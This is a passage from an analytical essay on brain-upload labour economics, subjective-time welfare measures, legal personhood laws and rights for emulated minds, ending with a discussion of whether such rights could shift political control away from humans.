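The debt grows with speed if the copy has to buy its own computer, because hardware for a mind a thousand times faster costs about a thousand times as much. The copy can't complete the 5,100-year term. A working life of a hundred subjective years would reduce its debt of 20,000 by only about 300. It could settle most of the rest by selling the computer, but only if its contract allowed the sale.

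A copy that rents its computer and owes only for its training is in the second position. It can be free after four subjective years, slightly fewer than at human speed, because little interest builds up in a day and a half of calendar time. The short calendar term also protects it from slow changes in the economy. If surpluses halve every two years, they fall by only about a tenth of a per cent in that time. Over the five calendar years in the first row, they would fall by more than four-fifths, and the copy could never repay. It would still face competition, since a lender could finance thousands of new copies in the same trade within days.

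In 1994, Hanson suggested that interest rates might rise with the speed of uploads if faster uploads could increase their wealth proportionally faster. The third row assumes this, so the copy pays 10 per cent for each year it lives through and is free after about the same subjective time as at human speed. Hanson has since called it a myth that faster minds would by themselves greatly speed up growth, so the true rate is probably lower. In an economy that doubles every month, wealth grows at a rate of about 830 per cent a calendar year, or 0.8 per cent a subjective year. At that interest rate, a debt of 20 takes 4.1 subjective years to repay. But a debt of 20,000 would grow by about 166,000 a calendar year, while the copy's surplus would be only 5,000, so no sensible lender would finance the computer on these terms and the copy would have to rent.

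### Rights over one's own speed

In a talk in New York, Anders Sandberg asked whether emulated humans should have "time-rate rights", meaning a right to live in real time so that they can deal properly with the rest of society. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reported the talk, and its author said he would like to add the idea to his own list of rights for conscious software.

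The cost of such a right depends on who uses it. A poor upload running at a thousandth of human speed would need somebody to pay another 9.99 a year for it to run in real time. A fast upload would save 9,990 a year by slowing to human speed, but its employer would lose nearly all its work and might refuse to hire anyone who planned to use the right. A smaller entitlement of a hundred hours a year at human speed would cost only about 0.11. Since a slow upload otherwise experiences less than nine hours a year, this would give it far more time to see a lawyer, follow the news and vote.

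An upload with a case before a human court might prefer a right to pause after filing its claim and restart for the ruling. Courts can already order people to leave things as they are until a case ends. The pause would need the same safeguards as storage for a debtor (no interest and a guaranteed restart), plus a ban on the employer running another copy from the same file. Only the upload should be able to request the pause, or employers would use storage to silence anyone who complained.

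Pausing would be painful for an upload with friends. If it paused for a two-year case while its community ran at k = 1,000, its colleagues would live through 2,000 years and would all have retired or ended before it woke. Some uploads would put up with a bad job rather than lose everyone they know. A whole team could pause together, but only if every member agreed.

Contracts could also count subjective years. An upload at k = 1,000 would then complete a ten-year term in less than four calendar days. Counting calendar years rewards an employer for raising k, because he gets more work from the same term. But if only subjective years counted, he could store the upload for decades and still be entitled to the rest of its service. A safer contract would end after, for example, ten subjective years or one calendar year, whichever came first. Compensation should also be calculated in subjective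 years. If an employer kept an upload's surplus of 5 per subjective year for two calendar years at k = 1,000, the upload has lost 10,000, but a court that counted calendar years would award only 10.

These rules work only if the upload knows how fast it is running. It can't tell from its own experience, particularly in a virtual world where its employer controls when the sun rises. It would need a time signal that the employer couldn't alter, and an inspector who could compare the signal with the machine's records.

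A government could instead cap the speed of uploads until they had some share in making the law. Employers could get the same hours of work by running more copies at lower speeds, so they would lose only the advantages of speed itself, some of which disappear anyway when rivals are equally fast. But the cap would be as hard to enforce as a limit on copying. Upload judges might work better. They could run at the same speed as the parties and apply human laws within hours, but they couldn't help an upload who objected to the laws themselves.

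Early laws would prevent much of the delay. Hanson told MIT IDE that the change to an upload economy might take only five years once it began, so people should prepare before clear signs appear. He mainly meant protecting human incomes and allowing uploads to develop quickly, but his reasoning applies at least as well to protections for the uploads. If the first uploads run near human speed, they would experience a ten-year wait for a law as about ten years, whereas after the shift to k = 1,000 uploads would experience the same wait as 10,000 years.

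## Does a faster mind have more welfare at stake in each hour?

An upload that waits 10,000 subjective years for a law has suffered a thousand times as much as a human who waits ten years only if subjective time is the right measure of suffering. Several leading writers on digital minds assume that it is, so that an hour of pain at k = 1,000 is as bad as a thousand hours of the same pain for a human. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made it a principle that subjective length is the relevant measure where the length of an experience matters in itself. Shulman and Bostrom rely on the same idea when they argue that digital minds could have most of the welfare in the future.

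In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. They also propose that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. If both claims are right, an upload at k = 1,000 has as much experience in an hour as a thousand copies at human speed.

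In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023), Andreas Mogensen argues against the common view that a pain of a given intensity and clock duration is worse if it feels longer. He accepts that a fast upload could pack many lifetimes into a few hours. But he finds clock time a more plausible measure than it may first appear, though he offers no positive argument for it.

### Believing that time is long, and feeling it

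Judged duration is how long someone believes an experience lasted. Felt duration is how long it feels while it is happening. If a woman is in pain for six minutes but always believes it lasted five, her mistake makes her no better off. Mogensen therefore concludes that if subjective time matters, it must be felt duration that matters.

Psychologists have mostly studied judged duration, which can be unrelated to how fast time seems to pass. Sylvie Droit-Volet and colleagues found that people's reports of how fast time seemed to be passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone had lasted, for tones of up to half a minute. People with depression often say that time drags, yet their estimates of duration don't differ significantly from other people's.

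Neither kind of duration is the same as k. Time can seem to pass slowly for an upload running at any speed, and if its virtual world runs as fast as it does, an hour in that world will feel like an ordinary hour even at k = 1,000. Mogensen therefore looks for whatever changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asks whether its normal level could differ between kinds of mind.

### Fast thoughts in a slow world

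The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think time seems slow when our thoughts run fast compared with the events around us. They use this to explain what people report after narrowly escaping death. In interviews with such survivors published in 1977, Noyes and Kletti spoke to a student whose steering had failed at 60 miles an hour. The car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although it took only a few seconds. Most of the people they interviewed said their thoughts had speeded up. But these reports are memories, so they can't show how much of the slowness people felt at the time and how much they added later.

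In 2007, Stetson and colleagues tested whether fear also speeds up vision. They dropped volunteers 31 metres into a net. Each wore a wrist display that switched between a number and its negative image slightly too fast to read. If the volunteers had been seeing in slow motion, they could have read the number as they fell. They couldn't, although they judged their own falls to have lasted about a third longer than other people's. This result is compatible with Arstila and Phillips's theory that thoughts speed up but perception doesn't.

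Suppose they are right, and two people have the same ten-second burn. One has racing thoughts, so her ten seconds feel like minutes. Mogensen argues that this doesn't make her pain worse, because nobody would care how fast her memories and plans were moving if a theory hadn't identified that speed with felt duration. Racing thoughts might make the burn hurt more, for example by giving her more time to dread what comes next, but that would change the pain's intensity rather than its length.

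One could object that pain matters even though a description of it in terms of brain chemistry also seems unimportant. Mogensen replies that we know pain directly, whereas we have only a vague idea of felt duration. If a good theory of felt duration describes something that seems unimportant, we should suspect that felt duration seemed important only because our idea of it was vague.

His argument is convincing for the woman with the burn, whose thoughts speed up while her pain continues at its usual rate. It doesn't transfer well to an upload at k = 1,000, because the processes that produce the upload's pain speed up too. A human with a toothache that throbs once a second feels 3,600 throbs in an hour, while the upload feels 3.6 million, each a thousandth as long by the clock. We need to know whether the amount of pain depends on the number of throbs or their total clock time. Evidence from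 accident survivors and falling volunteers can't settle this, because nobody's pain has ever run a thousand times faster than normal.

Mogensen also doubts that we can compare amounts of thought between very different minds, since nobody has found a natural unit of thought. This is a serious problem for comparing a human with a hummingbird, but much less so for comparing an upload with its original, because they have the same kind of thoughts.

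### Does pain come in frames?

On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Karl Ernst von Baer suggested this in the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends a version of it today.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments, described by Herzog and colleagues (2020), in which people watched a stream of vertical lines, some with one half shifted slightly to the left or right. When two opposite shifts came within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancelled out and people saw neither. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled out, although the third came just 160 milliseconds after the second. The brain seems to collect what it sees for about 450 milliseconds, combine it, and then start again.

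If so, a human has about 8,000 such windows in an hour. An upload at k = 1,000 would have 8 million, because each would last 0.45 milliseconds. Counting frames therefore gives the same answer as counting subjective hours. But the experiments concern vision, and they don't show how to add up pain. They also don't show that experience stops between one window and the next. It could persist, as a picture on a modern screen does until the next one replaces it. White reviewed the evidence for frames in 2018 and was not persuaded that experience has them.

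Mogensen thinks a frame of pain cannot simply be the basic unit of suffering, because a mind with continuous experience seems possible. Such a mind would have no frames, infinitely many, or one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. In the last case, eight unbroken hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. A defender of frames therefore has to explain why having more of them makes a pain worse.

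A mind with faster frames might feel peaks of pain that a slower mind would blur together with milder moments. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and a pain of 8 is followed by a pain of 2. A mind that feels them separately has a total badness of 64 + 4 = 68, while a mind that blurs them into two moments at 5 has 25 + 25 = 50. Faster frames make no difference to a steady pain. They also wouldn't make things worse for an upload whose virtual body runs as fast as its mind, because each of its frames would cover the same part of a throb as a human's.

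Alternatively, pain might come in bursts with unnoticed gaps between them, and a faster mind might fit in more bursts. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, filling all the gaps would make the pain worse by a factor of at most

1 + y/x

With bursts of 150 milliseconds and gaps of 300, the factor can be at most 3. For it to reach 1,000, pain would have to fill only a thousandth of the time we think we spend in it. This calculation also assumes that the bursts stay the same length as the mind speeds up, which Mogensen says we have no reason to believe. In an upload whose every process speeds up equally, the bursts would shrink as much as the gaps, so pain would fill the same share of each hour and the factor would be exactly 1. If the gaps did fill up, the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time, which does not support the common view.

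Mogensen summarised his case in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, and one reader asked what would follow if the bursts of pain had no duration. Their total duration would then be zero however much they hurt, so we would have to measure the pain by counting the bursts, and twice as many bursts would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen found the objection interesting and said he would have to think about it more.

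### The replayed life

Many people believe in subjective time because of a thought experiment. Probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death, and engineers later replay the recording as a conscious simulation. One replay takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but both go through exactly the same steps, and the simulated Simone can never tell how fast she is running. Her pains and pleasures therefore seem to add up to the same total in both replays.

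Mogensen asks what it means to say that Simone can't tell two replays apart. We have to compare the replays moment by moment, so we need a way to match their moments. If we match them by clock time, the replays are very different, because ten minutes in, one Simone may be a teenager while the other is a newborn. If we match them by subjective time, we assume the view we wanted to prove.

If we instead call two experiences indistinguishable whenever there is some way of matching their moments so that the subject can't tell the difference, then indistinguishable experiences can still differ in how bad they are. Suppose a mind that remembers only the last few milliseconds feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. If we match each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, the mind can't tell any pair apart, yet the two-second pain is surely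 worse.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on what Simone can notice, but a defender of subjective time can rely on the computation instead. If the forgetful mind runs at the same speed in both cases, it goes through twice as many steps in two seconds as in one, while Simone's replays all have the same number of steps. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has steps but no clock, so if a mind is a computation of this kind, its speed shouldn't affect its welfare. Mogensen answers that the missing clock is a well-known defect of the model, because real thinking takes time and a complete theory of the mind has to include how much. That is true, but timing might be needed to explain how Simone catches a ball and still have no effect on how much she suffers.

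Mogensen (2023) also suggests that neither clock time nor felt time may matter in itself. Longer pains might be worse because of some deeper property that usually goes with length. In the version published in *Noûs*, Mogensen (2025) instead grants for the sake of argument that felt duration would plausibly explain why the replays are equally good, if they are. He still denies that they are.

Replays also pose a problem for clock time as a measure. Another reader of the forum summary pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pause between steps without slowing the signals inside it. If Simone feels nothing during the pauses, a replay slowed this way contains no more pain than a fast one. A replay that took just as long on a processor with slower signals could contain far more, even though the steps would be the same.

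Suppose a thousand uploads are in pain, each running at human speed on its own computer. Their employer moves them all to one computer that is a thousand times as fast and runs each of them for a thousandth of every second. None of them notices any change. If we count only the clock time during which a mind is running, the move has cut their suffering by 99.9 per cent, but it is hard to believe that it has helped anyone. A defender of clock time could say that the pain continues through the pauses, but then putting an upload with a headache into storage for a weekend would add two days to the headache.

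This is a strong reason to prefer subjective time, or something that varies with it, when comparing uploads. It doesn't show that a boring hour counts for more than an absorbing one at the same speed, and Mogensen's argument against that claim still stands.

### What else could settle the measure?

Jason Schukraft, who studied animals' experience of time for the research group Rethink Priorities, defended subjective time in 2020 by comparing duration with intensity. If two animals get the same electric shock and one feels more pain, we care about the pain and not the shock, and he saw no reason to treat duration differently. Mogensen agrees that we should care about how long a burning sensation lasts and not how long the hand touches the hot stove, but he replies that a clock can also measure how long the sensation lasts. He is right that the comparison doesn't favour subjective time, though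 it doesn't favour clock time either.

Schukraft estimated a 70 per cent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, while Mogensen prefers 10 to 30 per cent. Part of the evidence for such differences is how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady, which is about 60 times a second for humans, 146 for a bird called the pied flycatcher and 15 for a leatherback turtle. Engineers would set an upload's speed, so nobody would have to infer it from such tests. This wouldn't change Mogensen's mind, because he doubts that such differences matter, not that they exist.

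The philosopher Geoffrey Lee doubts that we can measure subjective duration. He thinks only the briefest units of experience have a felt length, so a whole hour doesn't have one. Mogensen replies that we could add up the units. For an upload and its original, the totals for an hour would differ by a factor of k. But if Lee is right, "a thousand hours" describes how much the upload's mind did in that hour, not how long the hour felt.

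One can also defend subjective time without a theory of how time feels. If E(t) is how good or bad an upload's experience is at clock time t, the two measures of its welfare are

W(clock) = ∫ E(t) dt

W(subjective) = ∫ E(t) · k(t) dt

A pianist who plays a sonata at double speed plays the same notes in half the time. If the length of a life is like the number of notes, we should weigh each pain by how much of the life it takes up, as the second formula does. Someone who measures by clock time will answer that pain is more like the sound, which really is shorter. The analogy clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. On either view, k should enter the calculation only once. If we already count an upload's life as 82 subjective years, giving each year extra weight because the upload runs fast would be double counting.

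### A month at a thousand times human speed

Suppose an employer keeps an upload in bad conditions for 30 days at k = 1,000, so that it lives through about 82 years. Each hour scores −1, and for simplicity the upload never sleeps.

| What we add up | One upload at k = 1,000 | One upload at k = 1 | A thousand uploads at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective hours | −720,000 | −720 | −720,000 |
| Calendar hours | −720 | −720 | −720,000 |
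| Steps of computation, scaled to match at k = 1 | −720,000 | −720 | −720,000 |

If neither kind of time matters in itself, the answer depends on what matters instead. Counting steps of computation gives the same result as counting subjective hours. If the number of different experiences is what matters, 82 years of checking identical invoices might count for little more than one month of the same work. So rejecting both kinds of time doesn't produce a compromise between −720 and −720,000.

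Someone who isn't sure which measure is right could average the two, weighting each by its probability of being right. With a 20 per cent chance that subjective hours count and an 80 per cent chance that calendar hours do, the month scores about −144,600, roughly 200 times as bad as the same month at human speed. Someone who used this average would worry a great deal about fast uploads even if they doubted that subjective hours count.

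But this average holds the human's month fixed and lets the upload's vary. We could instead fix the upload's month at −720 on both measures. The human's month is then −0.72 if subjective hours count and −720 if calendar hours do, with an average of about −576, so the upload's month is only about 1.25 times as bad. Neither measure gives a reason to fix one month rather than the other, so a small chance that subjective time counts isn't enough to show that fast uploads should come first.

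The same arithmetic applies to good conditions. Mogensen writes mainly about pain but expects his argument to cover pleasure too. If welfare is measured over calendar hours rather than subjective ones, running a happy upload faster gives it no more happiness per month, and someone who wanted to benefit uploads would do better to run more of them slowly.

### Losses that don't depend on how time feels

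Whether pain is measured in subjective or objective time, the upload loses other things during its 82 subjective years. Hanson expects those years to be most of an upload's useful career, whereas a human who spends a month in the same conditions still has the rest of her career ahead of her. The upload could have finished sixteen five-year projects, and it might also have learned another profession or raised a family. An objective-list theorist can count these missed achievements and relationships as losses without deciding how long anything felt.

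The employer also denies the faster upload far more choices. If it asks to leave every subjective morning, he refuses 30,000 times in the month, whereas he would refuse an upload at human speed 30 times. The harm isn't necessarily a thousand times as great, since the requests may all express one wish. But the upload will probably have had many other wishes in those 82 subjective years, and the employer will have frustrated those too.

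Time still matters to some desire theorists, who think that a desire matters more the longer someone holds it, or that welfare depends on how long a person has what she wants while still wanting it. They have to decide whether the upload's desire to leave lasted a month or 82 years. A theorist who counts only whether each desire comes true doesn't have to decide this.

Some of these harms might not require feelings. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that if getting what one wants is good for one, there are good reasons to think that some beings with no capacity for consciousness have welfare. If that is right, and if Caplan's unfeeling uploads have desires, a faster one could form more plans in a calendar month and so have more of them frustrated.

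## Would uploads have rights, and which would protect them at work?

An upload that asks 30,000 times to leave its job has legal recourse only if a court will hear its complaint. The court could treat the upload as its original, as a new person or as property. If the upload counts as its original, it keeps the original's rights, but so does every other copy, and they can't each be the sole owner of the original's house. If it counts as a new person, it has an adult's basic rights but no possessions. If it counts as property, it can expect at most protections similar to animal cruelty laws.

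A legal person need not be human, since American law already treats corporations, ships and municipalities as persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of legal personhood. The orthodox theory counts anything with legal rights or duties as a person, while the bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate rights and duties. The bundle theory makes it easier to imagine a law that gives uploads only some of these, such as the right to quit a job but not the right to vote.

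### Would American laws against AI personhood cover uploads?

Idaho barred AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects from personhood in 2022, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota as a third state and lists bills in six more. But Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban before passing their bill and kept only a general definition of "person".

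The sponsors of these laws were concerned with things other than uploads. Idaho's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on AI. Whether these laws would apply to an upload therefore depends mostly on their wording.

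Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, legislators and other public bodies from recognising eleven kinds of thing as persons. They include AI, inanimate objects and any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being, defined as a member of *Homo sapiens*. The law doesn't define AI. An upload's lawyer could argue that nobody designed its intelligence, so it isn't artificial; that something that thinks and talks isn't inanimate; and that software belongs to no taxonomic domain. A judge could easily answer that a mind running on a computer is what most people mean by artificial intelligence. The legislators' intentions wouldn't help either, since *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds signs in the law's history that its supporters wanted personhood for *Homo sapiens* alone, and an upload has no human cells. The upload might do better to claim that it is the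 person it was copied from, who was certainly human, but that will be hard to believe if that person is still alive.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* leaves less room for argument. It defines AI as any software, machine or system capable of "simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. An upload could object that it emulates a mind instead of simulating one, but the definition otherwise fits it well. The bill would declare the upload nonsentient, void its marriage and stop it from owning property. Anything it earned would go to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. An "owner" would include anyone who controls the system, so a firm could become an upload's owner just by running it. The owner would also have to supervise the upload and pay for harm it caused, which would discourage the owner from letting it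 go.

Laws like Utah's and the one proposed in Ohio would replace creation debt with ownership, which is worse. In Utah, legal personhood includes obligations as well as rights, and under Ohio's bill an AI system could not be liable for anything. An upload that can't owe money can't start life in debt, but only because the firm that paid for it owns it. The loans in Hanson's scenario require a legal system that already treats uploads as persons.

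A company might offer a way round the ban, since Idaho and Utah still recognise corporations as persons. An original could set up a company to own her copy's hardware and spend the copy's wages as the copy asked. The copy would then depend on the honesty of the original and of whoever inherited her shares. Ohio's bill would also stop the copy from serving as a director.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has asked a court to strike down Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face", and the case was still pending in June 2026. A state law also can't override the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans slavery without specifying who is protected. But in 2012 a federal court in California held that the amendment protects only persons, and dismissed a claim that SeaWorld kept five orcas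 as slaves. An upload would have a stronger case than an orca, but it would still have to convince a court that it was a person.

None of the state laws or bills has an expiry date. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost suggests that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. A review triggered by an assessment would suit uploads better, because the first upload might appear a year after a renewal.

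### Would people sympathise with uploads?

Caplan expects most people, and therefore the law, not to see uploads as human. His prediction gained some support in March 2026, when Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2, though LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no further progress after April. Research on public opinion also supports it for now. Ladak and Caviola (2025) found that people doubt that humanlike AI could be conscious, even if it emulated a whole brain.

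The Regulatory Review reports a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. An upload would have a stronger claim to feel than an ordinary AI system, because it would be a copy of a brain that did feel.

Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to forecast how public opinion would change once digital minds exist. The experts expected most citizens to accept within ten years that such minds are real, about half to support basic protection from harm, and about a third to support civil rights as well. These are guesses, and they cover digital minds of every kind, not just uploads, but they suggest that Caplan underestimates how much people's views could change.

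The difference between a half and a third could matter a great deal to a worker. A majority that supported only protection from harm might ban the threats of pain that Caplan imagines while letting employers keep unpaid uploads who can't quit. Pets have roughly this status, and many owners treat them well, but pets have no say in whether they stay.

Sympathy will also depend on who the upload is. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, predicts that people who hope to upload themselves will campaign for upload rights while they are still alive. Voters who regularly talk to an uploaded parent will probably support those rights too, but the millionth copy of a lawyer, who checks invoices in a data centre and never speaks to a human, has no voter who knows her personally.

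### Who controls the hardware?

Even an upload with full civil rights would be easier to harm than a human worker. Chomanski borrows the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which a woman is vulnerable to a man if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that she is less vulnerable if the need is less vital, if other people can also supply it, or if rules limit his freedom to withhold it. An upload on its employer's computer is highly vulnerable on all three counts. It cannot exist without a computer, nobody else can supply one unless the upload can move, and the employer could edit or erase the upload without anyone noticing.

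Chomanski compares making an upload to a man called Balthasar accepting a genie's offer. The genie will turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. It will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality, or kill the child, by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible to accept if everyone in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. In a world like ours, the answer depends on what would stop him, or anyone else, from misusing the button.

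In a passage that Chomanski quotes from *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed that uploads should have strict privacy, and should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware might help. If an upload owned its hardware, a landlord who supplied only space and power could stop it by cutting off its electricity, but he would have no right to edit it, copy it or give its computer to somebody else. If the upload kept a backup elsewhere, the power cut would be little worse than a pause.

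These safeguards cost money, so competition could remove them. Suppose encryption raises an upload's running cost from 10 to 13. At the earlier wage of 15, an encrypted upload has nothing left after debt payments of 2, while an unencrypted rival has 3. If encryption is optional, uploads without it will get the work. If it is compulsory and inspectors can enforce the rule, copying stops at a wage of 18 instead of 15, so employers pay for the protection.

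Chomanski objects that the officials who enforce such rules are no better than the owners they are supposed to control, so we have no more reason to trust them with power over uploads. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from compulsory reporting of suspected abuse or from investigations by child protection services. He also notes that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals, as well as rats and mice, the species that researchers use most. Voters could remove bad officials, but he doubts they would take the trouble to find out how uploads were doing.

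Legal ownership is worth little if nobody enforces it. But officials and owners have different incentives, even if their characters are the same. An owner may profit every day from mistreating an upload, whereas a salaried inspector gains nothing from it unless the owner bribes him. An owner who has to bribe an inspector and keep his own engineers quiet is also more likely to be caught than one who answers to nobody.

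### Could uploads pay for their own protection?

Chomanski would rather let uploads buy protection from competing agencies. He assumes they would earn an income and spend some of it on security. Agencies would look for mistreated uploads because each one is a potential customer, and they might find those kept in secret by monitoring energy use. An upload that disliked its agency could switch to another, so it would never depend on one protector's goodwill.

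An upload on a subsistence wage has little to spend on protection. At a wage of 15, it can pay an agency at most 3 a year, which leaves nothing for anything else. Someone who enslaved it would gain 5 a year, made up of that 3 and the 2 that went to its lender, so he could outbid the upload for any agency that takes money from both sides. If the wage fell to 12, the upload would have nothing to offer, while enslaving it would still be worth 2 a year. An upload that is already enslaved has no income, so it cannot pay an agency either.

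A copy family could get better terms by buying protection in bulk. If a million members each paid 0.1 a year, an agency would receive 100,000 to guard minds that are nearly identical and often run in the same buildings. This could work well for copies whose family knows where they are, but it would not help a stolen copy that the family had never heard of.

Chomanski's proposal for emulated animals might suit poor uploads better. Since an animal can't hire an agency, he suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. Suppose an owner has withheld 5 a year in wages from each of a thousand uploads for three years. A court that ordered him to repay the 15,000 could give a third of it to the investigator who found the uploads, so the uploads would need no savings to sue. Chomanski admits that investigators would benefit from abuse, but suggests that companies insuring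 uploads' creators against such lawsuits would have an interest in preventing it. A court would first have to accept that the uploads had a legal claim to their wages.

He would also let uploads choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete to protect them in return for taxes. But an upload emigrates by sending its file, so unless someone deletes the version left behind, one copy arrives in the new country while another keeps working in the old one. The upload also needs access to its own file, a connection that its employer can't block and a computer in the new country. A government that wanted tax revenue would have little reason to provide a computer for an upload with 3 a year to spare, and might raise more by attracting employers with weak labour laws. Free choice of citizenship would therefore do most for well-paid uploads, who could probably protect themselves without it.

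### Which harms would other rights prevent?

| Proposal | Main harm it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Integration into ordinary law and markets | Legal slavery and segregation | Subsistence pay, debt and eviction |
| Equal moral status, with consent and inspection | Hidden abuse and unfair treatment of machines | Low pay, and the power of the inspectors |
| Limits on copying | Falling pay | Hidden copies, and control by whoever owns the hardware |
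| A time limit on creation debt | Debt for life | Pay close to running cost |
| A funded right to leave | Being trapped with one employer | Bad terms that every employer offers |

Hanson advises integrating uploads with humans, including by letting them use the same institutions. He thinks that treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily might be particularly unwise. To explain why integration keeps the peace, he says that short people don't kill all the tall people because some of their best friends are tall and because they know blond people might be next. This argument is about human safety, so it gives the least protection to uploads that nobody fears. In the comments on *3. Uploading*, a reader points out that troublesome uploads can be powered down or copied less often.

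Bostrom and Shulman start from morality instead, proposing that two beings with the same functions and experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They say nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent if it can give it. They add that consent isn't enough, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass". They therefore say we should also avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. If an employer wanted to edit an upload, a version saved before the edit could observe the effects and veto the change.

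They also think that governments will have to inspect private computers, because an owner could otherwise imprison or torture minds without anyone knowing. The inspector could be a digital mind that sees everything on the computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then deletes its memories. Its code could be public. This partly answers Chomanski, because an inspector that remembers nothing can't blackmail anyone. Somebody would still have to decide which crimes it looks for and what happens after it reports one.

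Effective limits on copying would keep wages up, though a single country might not be able to maintain them. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need such limits anyway, to keep a universal safety net affordable.

A time limit on creation debt is easier to enforce, because a lender who wants a court's help has to show when the loan began. Suppose the law cancels the debt after seven years for uploads that run at human speed. To recover 20 at 10 per cent interest in that time, a lender needs about 4 a year, rather than the 2 that covers interest alone. If the least demanding lawyer still insists on a surplus of 3, copying stops at a wage of about 17 instead of 15. Lenders would refuse to fund copies they expected to earn less than that. If pay fell later, the copy would still go free after seven years, like an indentured servant at the end of a fixed term.

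A right to leave an employer would do more for an upload's daily treatment, since an employer who can lose workers has a reason to treat them tolerably. But an upload that resigns still needs a computer to run on. A law could forbid employers to control the computers their workers run on, and a fund could pay for 90 days at full speed between jobs. At a running cost of 10 a year, each departure would cost the fund about 2.5. If one worker in ten left each year, the fund would need about 0.25 per worker a year, less than 2 per cent of an annual wage of 15. An upload that found no work in that time could run at a thousandth of full speed for 0.01 a year. The right to leave, like the right to withdraw consent, would also have to cover the upload's file.

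Inspection and the right to leave work best together. An inspector can find uploads that aren't allowed to resign, but can't easily judge whether a manager is unkind or a job is pointless. An upload can judge that for itself, and the right to leave lets it act on that judgment.

### How many votes should a copy family have?

Full civil rights would normally include a vote, and copying uploads would be a cheap way to create voters. If running an upload costs 10 a year, running a million for election day alone costs about 27,000, or the yearly pay of roughly 1,800 uploads at a wage of 15. Requiring voters to have run for a year would raise the cost to 10 million, which a rich faction could still afford. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. They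 also suggest that a democracy might limit the political power of illegally made copies, so that nobody gains by making them.

*3. Uploading* proposes that an upload inherit the vote of the biological person it came from and share that one vote with any copies it makes. This stops anyone from gaining a majority by making copies, but it could leave upload workers with almost no say. If a billion uploads descended from 1,000 people, they would have 1,000 votes between them in a world of billions of human voters.

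The essay applies the same rule to human rights and moral worth, which is much harder to defend. A right not to be tortured can't be shared among copies the way a vote can. If a million copies had one person's moral worth between them, torturing one would be a millionth as bad as torturing a human, although it would hurt just as much. Copies could share votes and still each have full protection from harm.

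### Could rights for uploads cost humans their control?

Humans might lose control of society without any revolt, by giving uploads the same rights that humans have. Uploads who can vote could become a majority of voters, and whoever wins elections also controls the army. With property rights, uploads could outcompete humans at work and end up owning the most important firms. A single court ruling might start the process, and taking the rights back would be difficult.

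Uploads with ordinary human values could still be dangerous for humans. If a small group of people each needed a trillion dollars to live well, the rest of us might decide to let the group die out humanely and spend the money on others. Uploads might come to see humans the same way if digital minds can live very well on a tiny fraction of what a human uses. But people also support their grandparents, protect rare species and respect the property of those who produce nothing. Uploads copied from humans would probably share these habits, particularly if keeping humans alive used only a minute part of their wealth.

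Subsistence wages make an economic takeover less likely, because uploads that keep 3 a year can't buy up the economy. If they try to form a union, their employer can replace them with copies that won't join. Uploads could get rich if the law restricted copying or let them own the rights to their files, so the reforms that would raise their pay would also increase their power. A human who wanted both fair pay for uploads and lasting human control would have to choose how much of each to give up.

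Most protections at work, however, don't require a vote. An upload could own its computer, resign and complain to an inspector in a country where only humans vote. Fear of losing control is therefore a reason to limit copying or voting, but not to let firms own their workers. Under this compromise, though, uploads would depend on human voters to keep the protections, and many of those voters might own shares in the firms that employ uploads.

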